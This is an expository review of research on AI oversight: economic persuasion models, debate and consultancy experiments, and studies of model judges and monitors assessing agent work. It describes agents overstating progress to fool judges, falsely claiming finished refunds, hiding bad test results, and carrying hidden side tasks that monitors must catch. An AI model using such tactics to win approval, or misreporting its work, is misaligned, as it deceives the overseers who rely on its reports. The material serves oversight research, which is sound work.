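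They assumed that the listener commits to the rule before hearing the speaker. Otherwise the listener might hear the claim, suspect that the speaker has chosen the stronger fact, and check the other one. But they proved that, when the number of possible cases is finite, some optimal rule needs no commitment, because the speaker has a best strategy that makes following the rule the listener's best choice too. An agent in training may not use that strategy, so a designer would be safer writing the rule into the system.

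In this model, the agent's message helps the approver by pointing to the evidence worth checking. Eloquence doesn't help the agent, because the decision depends only on the score the check reveals. This supports separate verification, provided that the check is reliable and the designer knows which facts matter and what score to require for approval.

### When the speaker chooses the evidence

Even genuine evidence can favour the speaker who decided what to look for. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) described a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate a defendant and must report the result honestly to a judge. The judge knows how the investigation works, wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers both kinds of error equally bad. Before the investigation, she and the prosecutor both put the probability of guilt at 30 per cent.

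Without any evidence, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30 per cent of defendants. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that, out of every 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Exactly half of the incriminated defendants are then guilty, which leaves the judge indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and the model assumes that she convicts. She therefore convicts 60 per cent of defendants, although she knows that only 30 per cent are guilty.

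The judge is right about 70 defendants in 100, because she convicts all 30 guilty ones and acquits 40 of the 70 innocent ones. She would also have been right about 70 if she had acquitted everyone without listening. The investigation doesn't harm her on average, but only the prosecutor benefits from it.

An agent that chooses its own tests is in the prosecutor's position. If 30 per cent of its code changes are sound, it could choose tests that all the sound changes and three in seven of the faulty ones pass. An approver who needs only even odds that a change is sound would then approve 60 per cent of the changes.

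Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that the speaker gains at least as much in this model as in any other form of communication with the same listener. As long as the judge updates correctly, therefore, no argument, honest or not, can win the prosecutor convictions in more than 60 per cent of cases. This limit is the prior probability of guilt divided by the probability the judge requires to convict, here 0.3 divided by 0.5.

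If the judge required 90 per cent certainty, the ceiling on convictions would fall to a third of defendants. Suppose she could commit to that bar in advance while still considering wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad. Out of 100 defendants, the prosecutor's best investigation would then incriminate the 30 guilty ones and only about 3 innocent ones, so the judge would be right about roughly 97. Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge can't make this commitment because she decides only after seeing the evidence, but a designer can set an approver's bar before training starts.

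### How a listener can lose by listening

None of these listeners does worse on average by listening, however biased the speaker is. They can always make the decision they would have made without the message, and they choose a different one only when, given the message, it is at least as good on average.

The argument applies to one person deciding alone, and it can fail when several people vote, even if they all update correctly. Suppose three departments vote on a change that will take 3 points from one of them and give the other two 1 point each. If nobody knows which department will lose, each expects to lose a third of a point, so all three vote against it. If the proposer proves which one will lose, the other two vote it through. When this happens with every such change, each department loses a third of a point per change on average. This problem doesn't arise when all the approvers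 want the same thing.

A single approver also loses the guarantee if they misjudge how the agent's words relate to the facts. Suppose the judge believes that the investigation incriminates one in seven innocent defendants, when it actually incriminates six in seven. She thinks an incriminated defendant is 75 per cent likely to be guilty, so she convicts. Out of 100 defendants, she convicts all 30 who are guilty and 60 who are innocent, and acquits the other 10. She is right about 40 of them, but would have been right about 70 if she had never seen the evidence. A judge who knew the true rate would have ignored the result, as she would for any investigation that incriminates more than three in seven innocent defendants.

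The approver who averages the agent's three best test results makes a similar mistake. They estimate the step's value at about 0.82, when the average step is worth 0.50. If they had read nothing and guessed 0.50, their typical error would have been only about 0.09.

The earlier model, in which training keeps the best-rated of 16 candidate steps, also depends on the approver making this kind of mistake. An approver who understood how persuasive training had made the justifications would have gone back to their first impression and done no worse than if the justifications had been withheld.

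Like the listeners in these models, an approver can know what the agent wants, because the designers chose the reward. But the approver also has to know how the agent argues, and training keeps changing that. A phrase that mostly accompanied good steps early in training may accompany bad ones later, and an approver who still trusts it as much will overrate those steps. Experiments are needed to measure how badly real approvers misread arguments.

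Misreading can also lead an agent to propose worse steps. A prosecutor doesn't determine whether a defendant is guilty, but an agent chooses what to propose. Suppose an agent has time to build only one of two versions of a code change, and the approver rates the finished change as a single step. The plain version is worth 0.5. The ambitious version is equally likely to be worth 0.8 or nothing, for an average of 0.4, and the agent learns its actual value by testing it after building it.

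A sceptical approver who knows that the agent has tested the ambitious version rates it 0 if the agent doesn't report a result. The agent then averages 0.4 for the ambitious version and 0.5 for the plain one, so it learns to build the plain one. An approver who treats silence as uninformative rates the ambitious version 0.4 when the agent doesn't report a result. The agent then gets 0.8 when the test goes well and 0.4 when it hides a bad result, which averages 0.6, so it learns to build the ambitious version even though that version is worth less.

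## Experiments on people and weaker models judging with an AI's argument

In the economists' models, listening to a speaker harms someone who decides alone only if they misread the speaker. To find out how often people and language models misread an AI, researchers have them judge questions with known answers and show the AI's argument to only some of them. In some experiments, the rest see the AI's recommendation without its reasons, much as an approver might see a command without the agent's message. In other experiments, they see nothing from the AI, so the comparison also includes the effect of learning which answer the AI favours.

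### Reasons attached to a recommendation

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) compared AI recommendations with and without reasons in a study of 1,626 people. Participants decided whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person. It got 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the LSAT questions right. Some participants worked alone, and others saw the AI's answer and confidence. The rest also saw reasons, which were highlighted words or sentences for the reviews and a short written argument for the LSAT. The researchers prepared the LSAT arguments themselves, including those for wrong answers.

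On the beer reviews, people working alone got 82 per cent right. They got 89 per cent right when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88 per cent when they also saw its reasons. Adding reasons made no significant difference to overall accuracy on any of the tasks.

These averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, reasons for the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they accepted its answer more often either way. On the book reviews, the same kind of explanation raised accuracy by 5 per cent even when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues point out that most people working alone got these reviews right, so participants may have noticed the AI's mistakes and learned to rely on it less. Participants also learned after every question whether they had been right. An approver who rates steps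 before the results are known rarely gets feedback that quickly.

How often people catch an AI's mistakes may also depend on how much work checking takes. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued that people tend not to check an explanation when checking takes about as much effort as doing the task themselves. They measured over-reliance as the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accepted, which is in effect a false approval rate.

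Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI suggested the wrong exit one time in five. In the first study, with 340 people, some saw only the suggested exit, while others saw the AI's route to it highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route ran through a wall. Highlighting the route reduced over-reliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares but made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25.

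The format of the explanation mattered too. Written directions ("left, up, right") described the same route, but people who read them accepted wrong exits about as often as people who saw no explanation. In a small follow-up, the highlighted route changed colour after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong exit. In another study, people relied less on wrong suggestions when they earned 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct maze.

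The researchers designed these explanations to always contain the evidence of the AI's mistake. An agent rewarded for approval would have no reason to highlight its route if a list of directions got more of its wrong exits accepted.

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested explanations that a model wrote itself. Eighty people, 16 in each condition, each judged 20 claims based on Wikipedia. Other people had written the claims to be hard to verify, and half were false. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) explained why each claim was true or false, and its verdict was right 78 per cent of the time.

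| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| The passages and the explanation | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against the claim | 73% | 56% |

People got 59 per cent of all claims right with no help, 73 per cent with the passages and 74 per cent with ChatGPT's explanation. They took about one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the passages. But when the explanation was wrong, they did worse than people who had seen only the claim. Many said that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted a passage, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic.

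People who got both the passages and the explanation spent as long as those who got only the passages, so they probably read the passages. But they were right less often than the passages-only group when the explanation was wrong, although with groups this small the gap could be due to chance. Showing people arguments for both sides made them more accurate when ChatGPT's verdict was wrong but less accurate when it was right.

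### One advocate or two

In consultancy, the judge can question the advocate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in the judge's position. Consultancy is usually compared with debate, in which a second advocate argues for the opposite answer.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) asked people to choose between two answers to hard questions about science fiction stories they hadn't read. The advocates, who had the full story, could argue freely and quote short passages, and the software marked genuine quotations so the judge could trust them. In the consultancies, the single advocate had an even chance of being assigned the wrong answer. Some advocates were people, mostly student debaters from New York University, and the others were GPT-4.

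Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, took questions from the same collection and used GPT-4-Turbo as the advocate. The model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the system kept the one that a second model rated most likely to persuade. The judges were 21 trained people and several language models. When there was only one advocate, both studies gave it twice as much space as each of two opponents got in a debate, so that judges could read about the same amount in total.

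| Study | Advocates | Judges | No argument | One advocate | Two opposed advocates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Michael and colleagues didn't test a group without arguments, so their 50 per cent is the accuracy expected from guessing. A single advocate improved accuracy in every row, even though it defended the wrong answer half the time. Adding a second advocate improved accuracy further, except when GPT-4 argued before Michael and colleagues' judges, where the small difference was not significant.

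Human advocates defending the wrong answer fooled the judge 40 per cent of the time, so judges still did better than guessing. Judges knew that the advocate might be lying. They could ask for quotations and draw conclusions when the advocate gave none, as Grossman's apple buyers do when a box has no label.

GPT-4 was much worse at defending wrong answers. Judges accepted its wrong answers only 13 per cent of the time, but they rejected its right answers 26 per cent of the time. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 argued for wrong answers so poorly that judges could tell, while its arguments for right answers could never fully remove their doubts. A sceptical judge can therefore make more false refusals than false approvals.

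When judges with a single human advocate chose the wrong answer, the most common reason, in 52 per cent of cases, was that they failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest advocate. Judges were also too confident. Michael and colleagues scored each judge by the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave the right answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. A judge who said 50–50 at the start and stopped would have scored −1. Judges with a single human advocate averaged −1.24, although they picked the right answer 74 per cent of the time. The penalty for extra rounds explains at most about 0.2 of that, and confident mistakes explain much of the rest. If an approval system let approvers hand off only the steps they felt unsure about, they would still decide many of the steps they misjudge.

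The gain from a single advocate has not appeared in some newer experiments. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports a 2025 experiment in which people judged factual claims about COVID-19, a subject on which they already had beliefs. Their accuracy fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent with a single AI advocate and rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent with two opposing advocates. An advocate that agreed with a person's existing belief often strengthened it, whether or not it was true, and people often resisted an advocate that disagreed with them.

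*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found no benefit from a single expert either. Accuracy was 51.25 per cent before the consultancy and 48.75 per cent after it, a difference well within chance. Adding a second advocate did not reliably help when the judges were language models. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.85 to 90.40 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26 to 78.95 per cent, a drop that was not quite statistically significant.

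### Advocates that choose what to defend

An agent that justifies a step normally chose the step itself. In the experiments with a single advocate so far, the researchers chose which answer it had to defend. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also notes this about some of this work. Who chooses the answer affects how often the advocate is wrong and how well it argues when it is.

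*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) describes an experiment that measured models' beliefs about subjective questions and then had them argue. The models were more persuasive when defending a position they already held. An agent that has made an honest mistake may therefore be harder to catch than GPT-4 was when it had to defend an answer it could see was wrong.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared judging with one AI advocate to judging with two opposed ones. Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 served as the advocate, and the judges were three weaker models and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. The nine tasks had 128 questions each and covered reading comprehension, mathematics, logic, science and images. When the researchers assigned the answers to be defended, judges made better decisions with two advocates than with one on every task.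 The researchers cautioned that a single advocate that argues for the wrong answer half the time is probably an easy baseline to beat.

They then let the single advocate choose which answer to argue for, an arrangement called open consultancy. The judge was equally convinced whether the advocate chose the right answer or the wrong one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the advocate chooses correctly 80 times in 100 and the judge accepts 90 per cent of its answers, whether they are right or wrong. The judge then accepts 72 right answers and 18 wrong ones, so 80 per cent of the accepted answers are right, the same share as before judging. If acceptance were the reward, training would be as likely to reinforce a wrong answer as a right one. With two options per question, the judge is right 74 times in 100, compared with 80 if it had accepted every answer.

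Kenton and colleagues also added an opponent who argued against the answer the first advocate had chosen. The judge then followed the first advocate less often, which made the judge a little less accurate when the advocate was right but much more accurate when the advocate was wrong.

People may be better than these model judges at catching mistakes. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people answered difficult questions while chatting with an unreliable language-model assistant. They did substantially better than the model alone and better than they did unaided. To beat the model, they must have rejected its wrong answers more readily than its right ones. Kenton and colleagues regard this set-up as similar to open consultancy. More recent work has built on open consultancy. For example, *Confirmation bias* (2025) examines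 what happens when people are also given some further intervention.

### When the argument helps the judge

A judge who can check the evidence gains more from an advocate. Khan and colleagues tested this with GPT-4-Turbo as both advocate and judge. In one version, the advocate could argue but couldn't prove that its quotations were genuine. In a second, it could only quote from the story, and in a third, it could do both. With either one advocate or two, the judge was most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate when arguments were added, and least accurate with arguments alone.

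The design closest to the quotations-only version is separate verification in which the checker's note replaces the agent's message. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, however, the advocate still chose what to quote, and the software checked only that the words appeared in the story, so a genuine line could still mislead when quoted out of context. The comparison also used only a model judge, and people might respond differently. Model judges sometimes accepted quotations marked as unverified, despite instructions not to.

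Judges gain less from an AI's argument when they already have the information they need to answer. On three of Kenton and colleagues' tasks, only the advocates could read the article that contained the answer. Debate between two opposed advocates helped the judge on these tasks more than no argument did, but less than reading the article would have. On the other six tasks, the judge had the same information as the advocates, and debate gave little or no advantage over answering alone. The judge did worse with a single assigned advocate than with debate on every task, so wherever debate gave no advantage, a single advocate must have left the judge worse off than answering alone.

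An approver's own knowledge can also help by making the AI's mistakes obvious, as it seems to have done for people judging the book reviews. An approver who knows about the yearly tax report would refuse to let the agent delete `orders_2019`, while someone new to the company might allow it because the data had gone ninety days without reads.

How often the advocate is wrong matters as well. Suppose that an argument adds $G$ percentage points of accuracy when the AI is right and costs $L$ points when it is wrong, and that the AI is wrong in a share $q$ of cases. The argument then helps on average if

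$$(1-q)\,G > q\,L, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad q < \frac{G}{G+L}$$

In Si and colleagues' experiment, the explanation added 26 points over seeing the claim alone when it was right and cost 14 points when it was wrong. On those figures, people do better with it than with nothing as long as it is wrong less than 65 per cent of the time. Compared with the Wikipedia passages, the explanation added only 8 points and cost 19, so it stops being worthwhile once it is wrong about 30 per cent of the time. ChatGPT was wrong on 22 per cent of the claims, which is below both thresholds. (The calculation assumes that people would trust the explanations just as much if they were wrong more often.)

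An approver who can open the access log is in a similar position to the people who had the Wikipedia passages. Whether the agent's message helps depends partly on whether the approver would otherwise read the log or guess, and on whether the approver has time to read it, since the passages took two and a half times as long to use.

The same figures show how much making an advocate wrong half the time can affect the results. If ChatGPT's verdict had been wrong on half of the claims, people would have got 61 per cent right with its explanation and 66.5 per cent with the passages. In the actual experiment, they did slightly better with the explanation than with the passages. An agent in use might be wrong far less than half the time, but an approver who sees only steps that a filter has flagged as suspicious might face an agent that is wrong more often.

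### More persuasive advocates

Khan and colleagues also studied the effect of selecting for persuasive arguments by varying how many versions of each argument the advocate wrote before the system kept the most persuasive one. This resembles the earlier model in which training keeps the best-rated of 16 steps, but here the answer is fixed and only the argument for it changes.

The harder Khan and colleagues selected for persuasive arguments, the more often a single advocate won over the judge, and the less accurate the judge became. Advocates for wrong answers gained more from this selection than advocates for right ones. They think this may be because the models' earlier training had made them good at defending correct answers, which left more room for improvement in defending wrong ones. In terms of the earlier model, persuasiveness was making up for the value that wrong answers lacked.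 An advocate that won every time would reduce the judge's accuracy to 50 per cent, since half of the answers the advocate defended were wrong.

With two opposed advocates, selection had the opposite effect. Judges became more accurate as both sides got better at winning, because the advocate for the right answer gained more. Michael and colleagues' results point in the same direction. With one advocate, judges were less accurate when the debaters were skilled humans than when they were GPT-4 (74 per cent against 80). With two, they were more accurate (84 per cent against 78).

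When Khan and colleagues took a majority vote over repeated judgements by the same model, accuracy rose by 4 percentage points with two advocates but fell slightly with one. Voting averages out random errors, but it can't correct a mistake that the argument leads the judge to make every time. Using a stronger model as the judge also helped with two advocates but made little difference with one.

The best recent measure of how well AI persuades people is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems competed with laypeople, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI was reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their topics, did research beforehand, practised for hours and could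 win £1,000 bonuses. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

These experiments measured how much people's views changed, not whether those views became more accurate, so they don't give a rate of false approvals. They do suggest that much of the AI's advantage came from how quickly it could supply large amounts of information. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. Khan and colleagues likewise found that GPT-4-Turbo, as a judge, favoured longer arguments, so they set word limits. An approval system could also limit the length of justifications, but the agent could still report only its three best test results out of ten.

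Approval training could produce a more effective advocate than most of these experiments used. Khan and colleagues selected among sampled arguments without updating the model that wrote them, and Kenton and colleagues didn't train their advocates either. Khan and colleagues do mention a parallel project by Radhakrishnan that trained debaters with reinforcement learning. Training could find ways of arguing that would be very unlikely to appear among 16 samples. Khan and colleagues also warn that their models had been trained to be honest, which may have made them poor liars. An agent that had earned thousands of approvals by overstating its case might not give itself away as GPT-4 did.

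In the experiments by Khan and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues, judges did not see the advocates' private reasoning, so the results concern justifications, not reasoning traces. The judges also answered questions about settled facts, whereas an approver has to predict what an action will lead to and may have no story or article to check the prediction against.

The researchers also fixed the questions and answer options in advance, so these experiments can't show how an approver's misreading changes what an agent proposes, as it did with the plain and ambitious code changes.

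## Experiments that show a model judge the same actions with and without the agent's words

The record of an agent's work includes its actions, such as the pages it opened, the commands it ran and the files it changed, and whatever it wrote along the way. Researchers can keep the actions the same, change only the writing, and ask a model to judge each version. In most of these studies the model judges finished work, so it can see results that an approver rating a step in advance can't.

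### Reasoning that overstates progress

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) used 800 records of AI agents doing tasks on websites, such as booking and shopping. Each record contains screenshots, the agent's clicks and typing, and its brief reasoning before each action. Nine models that can read screenshots judged whether the agent had completed its task. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then rewrote the reasoning in failed runs, and the nine models judged those runs again.

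When the judges saw the agent's original reasoning, their false approval rates ranged from 6 per cent for o4-mini to 42 per cent for Pixtral-12B. GPT-4o's rate was 29 per cent. The published rates imply that 440 runs succeeded and 360 failed, so GPT-4o passed 105 of the failed runs. It passed about 203 of them when the reasoning claimed progress that the agent hadn't made.

| Judge | What the rewrite added | False approvals before | False approvals after | Absolute rise | Relative rise |
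|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Progress that had not happened | 29.2% | 56.5% | 27.3 points | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Other false claims | 15.6% | 23.4% | 7.8 points | 50% |
| o4-mini | Other false claims | 6.4% | 13.9% | 7.5 points | 117% |

o4-mini has the largest relative rise in false approvals, but its rate after the rewrite is less than half of GPT-4o's rate before the rewrite. The paper's headline figure, a rise of up to 90 per cent, is also relative.

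Rewrites that changed the tone but added no new claims had less effect. Making the agent sound more confident raised false approvals by 5 to 10 points, and making it sound more careful had a smaller effect. The judges mainly accepted false statements they could have checked against the screenshots. Trouble reading images explains only part of this. When the researchers replaced the screenshots with written captions, false claims of progress still raised GPT-4o's false approval rate by 17.5 points.

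Since a second model wrote the misleading text, these figures measure how judges react to it, not how often agents produce it. In a smaller test, the agents wrote their own text. The researchers gave two agents built on GPT-5 mini the same 50 tasks, and told one to report problems plainly and the other to write confidently. Both succeeded about equally often. GPT-4o's pass rate for the confident agent was 22.9 points higher than the agent's true success rate. Some of that gap would probably have appeared without the confident wording, because GPT-4o also passes many failed runs when the reasoning is ordinary.

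Another weakness is that GPT-5 decided whether 500 of the 800 runs had succeeded. The researchers compared its labels with one person's on 50 tasks and found perfect agreement. But the scores they give for two other models on those tasks imply that only two or four of the 50 belonged to the class the models had to identify, so perfect agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. Wrong labels would probably distort the false approval rates more than the rises in those rates, because each run keeps its label when the text changes.

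### Warning the judge and removing the text

Warning the judges to rely on the actions and screenshots, and not to trust the reasoning blindly, reduced the effect of false claims of progress. With the warning, these claims raised GPT-4o's false approval rate by 18 points instead of 27. The increase shrank from 7.5 points to 3 for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, but only from 36 to 32 for Pixtral-12B. Having the judge first list what the task required also helped some models, but less consistently.

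Taking a majority vote over repeated judgements did little against false claims, as it had done little for Khan and colleagues' judges with a single advocate. GPT-4o's false approvals still rose in relative terms by about 93 per cent with 4 votes and about 84 per cent with 32. *Gaming the Judge* likens the extra computation to a drawback that Guan and colleagues reported in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) for monitors that read reasoning traces to detect misbehaviour.

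Withholding the agent's reasoning prevents any rewrite of it from affecting the judges, but it also made them miss more real successes. When the researchers removed the original, unaltered reasoning, recall (the share of successful runs that a judge passes) fell by up to about 13 percentage points, with the largest drop for o4-mini. The researchers think the judges had trouble interpreting the actions on their own. For example, a click on a numbered button is hard to interpret without knowing what the agent was looking for.

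Precision, the share of passed runs that had succeeded, barely improved. Withholding the agent's words therefore made the judges stricter without making them much better at telling successes from failures. Strong warnings also lowered recall, so some of their benefit came from making the judges stricter.

The published rates for o4-mini allow a rough count of both kinds of error. The second row assumes that all failed runs overstate their progress and that the judge treats successful runs as before. The third assumes that removing the reasoning does not change precision.

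| What o4-mini reads with the actions and screenshots | False refusals among 440 successes | False approvals among 360 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Original reasoning | 87 | 23 |
| Reasoning that overstates progress in every failed run | 87 | 50 |
| No reasoning | about 144 | about 19 |

Compared with showing the original reasoning, withholding it prevents about 4 false approvals and causes about 57 false refusals. Compared with showing reasoning that always overstates progress, withholding prevents about 31 false approvals and causes the same 57 false refusals. In the second case, withholding is better only if a false approval is almost twice as bad as a false refusal.

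The trade also depends on how much of the work is bad. Let $f$ be the share of failed work and $c$ the cost of a false approval, counted in false refusals. Against text that always overstates progress, withholding lowers the false approval rate by about 8.5 points and raises the false refusal rate by 13, so it is worthwhile when

$$8.5\,f\,c > 13\,(1-f), \qquad \text{or roughly} \qquad c > 1.5\,\frac{1-f}{f}$$

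If only 5 steps in 100 are bad, a false approval has to be about 29 times as harmful as a false refusal. Deleting a table that the accounts department needs may well be that much worse than leaving an unused one for another week. A misplaced comment in a draft would not justify so many refusals. These numbers come from one judge on web tasks, so they are more useful for illustrating the calculation than for predicting the trade-off in another system.

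The judges in this study date from 2025 or earlier. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5.6, on records from AgentRewardBench, which also supplied 300 of the earlier study's 800 runs. Given shortened versions of the agent's reasoning, the judges that write out their verdicts had a precision of 77 to 89 per cent and a recall of 35 to 65 per cent, so they rejected many real successes. The experiment did not test the judges without this reasoning, so it doesn't show whether newer judges depend on it more or less than o4-mini did.

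### Claims of success at the end of a run

Agents also make false claims when nobody has rewritten their text. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied simulated customer-service agents. Of 1,730 failed runs, 616 ended with a false claim of success, such as telling a customer that a refund had gone through when the database contained no refund. In 753, the agent admitted that it couldn't do the task, asked whether to proceed, or handed the customer over to a person. The other 361 were unclear.

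Five models judged a sample that included about 95 of these false successes and 105 real ones. Advani varied what the models could read and scored them by AUROC, which here is the chance that a judge finds a randomly chosen false success more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

| Judge | Full record | Closing message removed | All of the agent's language removed |
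|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.545 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.605 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.479 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.545 |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.550 |
| Average | 0.529 | 0.560 | 0.545 |

Removing the closing message helped four of the five judges slightly. With samples of this size, each score has a standard error of about 0.04, so most of the differences could be due to chance. All the scores are close to what guessing would produce. Even when Advani gave the judges the full task specification, which the agents didn't have, none scored above 0.64. Withholding the agent's words can do little to help a judge that can't tell from the tool results whether the refund went through.

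Advani attributes the judges' failure to confident closing language. As evidence, he compared how suspicious they found false successes and honest failures. Both kinds of run had failed, so a judge that recognised this would find them about equally suspicious and score near 0.5. The judges scored between 0.18 and 0.30, which means they usually found the honest failures more suspicious. But this range includes the conditions in which the judges never saw the closing message, so they must also have been reacting to something else in the record, perhaps a transfer to a human colleague when the agent gave up.

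A small additional test better isolates the effect of the closing message. Advani had GPT-4o rewrite the last message of 50 honest failures as a claim of success and left the rest of each run unchanged. On the 45 runs that had contained an explicit admission of failure, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed 11 verdicts (24 per cent). If such verdicts were used as the reward, an agent could sometimes raise its score by falsely claiming success instead of admitting failure.

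Withholding the closing message would remove that incentive, but it would also hide agents' admissions that they hadn't finished the task. In Advani's failed runs, these admissions were more common than false claims of success. An approver who reads "I can't process this refund" learns that the task is unfinished without inspecting the database.

The agents' words also contained information that the judges didn't use. Advani trained a simple statistical classifier on word frequencies in closing messages with known outcomes, and it scored 0.83 on new tasks. The comparison favours the classifier somewhat, because Advani had used the wording of the closing messages to decide which failures counted as false successes. But a version trained on everything except the closing message did almost as well in a separate test. In the economists' terms, the classifier, unlike the judges, had learned how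 the agents' messages relate to the facts. The classifier did worse when Advani moved it from airline to retail tasks or the reverse, where the wording is different.

Advani reports that judges also failed on AppWorld, a collection of tasks in personal apps such as email and shopping, where the agents write no closing message. But here he asked the judges only about failed runs, some of which the agents had recorded as successes. A perfect judge would call all of them failures and score about 0.5, so GPT-4o's best score of 0.54 is weak evidence of how well judges do without the agent's words.

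### Code reviewers who can read the author's account

Code review is closer to step-level approval, because the reviewer usually reads a change before it becomes part of the program. Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, had AI agents carry out 113 programming tasks in each of three set-ups, producing 339 code changes. A model compared each change with a reference solution and listed 882 problems in all. GPT-5.6 Sol then reviewed the changes in two review tools, without seeing the reference solutions. It could inspect the rest of the program in every review, but it could read what the agent had written and done in only some of them.

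| What the reviewer had besides the code | Share of the listed problems found |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.0% |
| The agent's full record, including commands and their output | 25.9% |
| Only the messages of the user and the agent | 29.0% |
| A set of questions drawn from the record, each linked to evidence in it | 30.4% |
| The full record, but only after a first look at the code | 27.1% |

The messages alone helped more than the full record, possibly because reviewers who had the full record opened only about a tenth of it. Reading the messages improved results in all six combinations of agent and review tool. The gain averaged 7.6 points on code by other models and 2.7 points on GPT-5.6 Sol's own code. A reviewer may learn less from an author's account when the two share assumptions, although this comparison is based on only 185 listed problems.

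One of the agents was working on a library that converts data between formats. It wrote that its new conversion function would still apply developers' own conversion rules, but the reviewer tested this and found that the function ignored them. Although the agent was wrong, it had pointed the reviewer to something worth checking, as a speaker does for the listener in Glazer and Rubinstein's model. This helped only because the reviewer could run the code.

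The share of faulty runs a reviewer flags can overstate how well it detects faults. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) took correct runs from a simulated support desk and inserted a single fault into each. One judge saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Four types of fault left the reply unchanged, so the judge could not detect them. It still flagged 34 to 76 per cent of these runs, and it flagged the faultless originals just as often.

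In Luo and colleagues' experiment, reviewers who saw the messages apparently didn't find more problems just by complaining more. Over all six combinations, they made 1,890 comments and covered 545 of the listed problems, while reviewers who saw only the code made 1,945 comments and covered 428. (Each listed problem counts twice here because both review tools reviewed every change.) Nobody checked how many of the remaining comments were correct, so the false refusal rate is unknown. The experiment doesn't give a false approval rate either.

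A more serious problem is that the reviewers who saw only the code had no description of the task. The messages include the user's original request, so some of the 6-point gain may come from knowing what the code was supposed to do. Nearly 99 per cent of the questions in the most successful version referred to something in the record beyond the request, which suggests that the agent's account also contributed. A fair test would give every reviewer the request and withhold only what the agent wrote.

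Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, found that descriptions written to get a bad change accepted could lead AI reviewers to miss known security flaws, and that withholding the author's text largely restored detection.

*R2E-Gym* (2025) examined models trained on coding agents' records to predict, without running the code, whether an agent had solved its task. These models relied heavily on the agent's written thoughts and less on the final code change. Optimistic thoughts could lead them to pass a faulty solution.

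### Traces that give the agent away

Besides helping judges understand competent or incompetent work, an agent's text can show that it is doing something it shouldn't. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), models that exploit a flaw in their scoring, manipulate data or follow instructions planted on a web page often say so in their reasoning traces. A monitor that reads the traces could catch misbehaviour that is hard to recognise from the actions alone. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026), access to the trace improved detection when the trace mentioned a hidden side task that the agent's tool calls didn't reveal.

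In the database example, a trace might contain "Deleting this table will also get rid of the record of my earlier mistake." An approver who saw only the command would have no reason to suspect this, and the agent would be very unlikely to mention it in its justification.

A monitor can read a model's reasoning and still draw the wrong conclusion. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, added misleading hints to multiple-choice questions and had a monitor look for models that relied on them. When a model wrote that it was using the hint, the monitor sometimes excused this as following instructions. The monitor also flagged many models that had mentioned the hint but kept their own answer.

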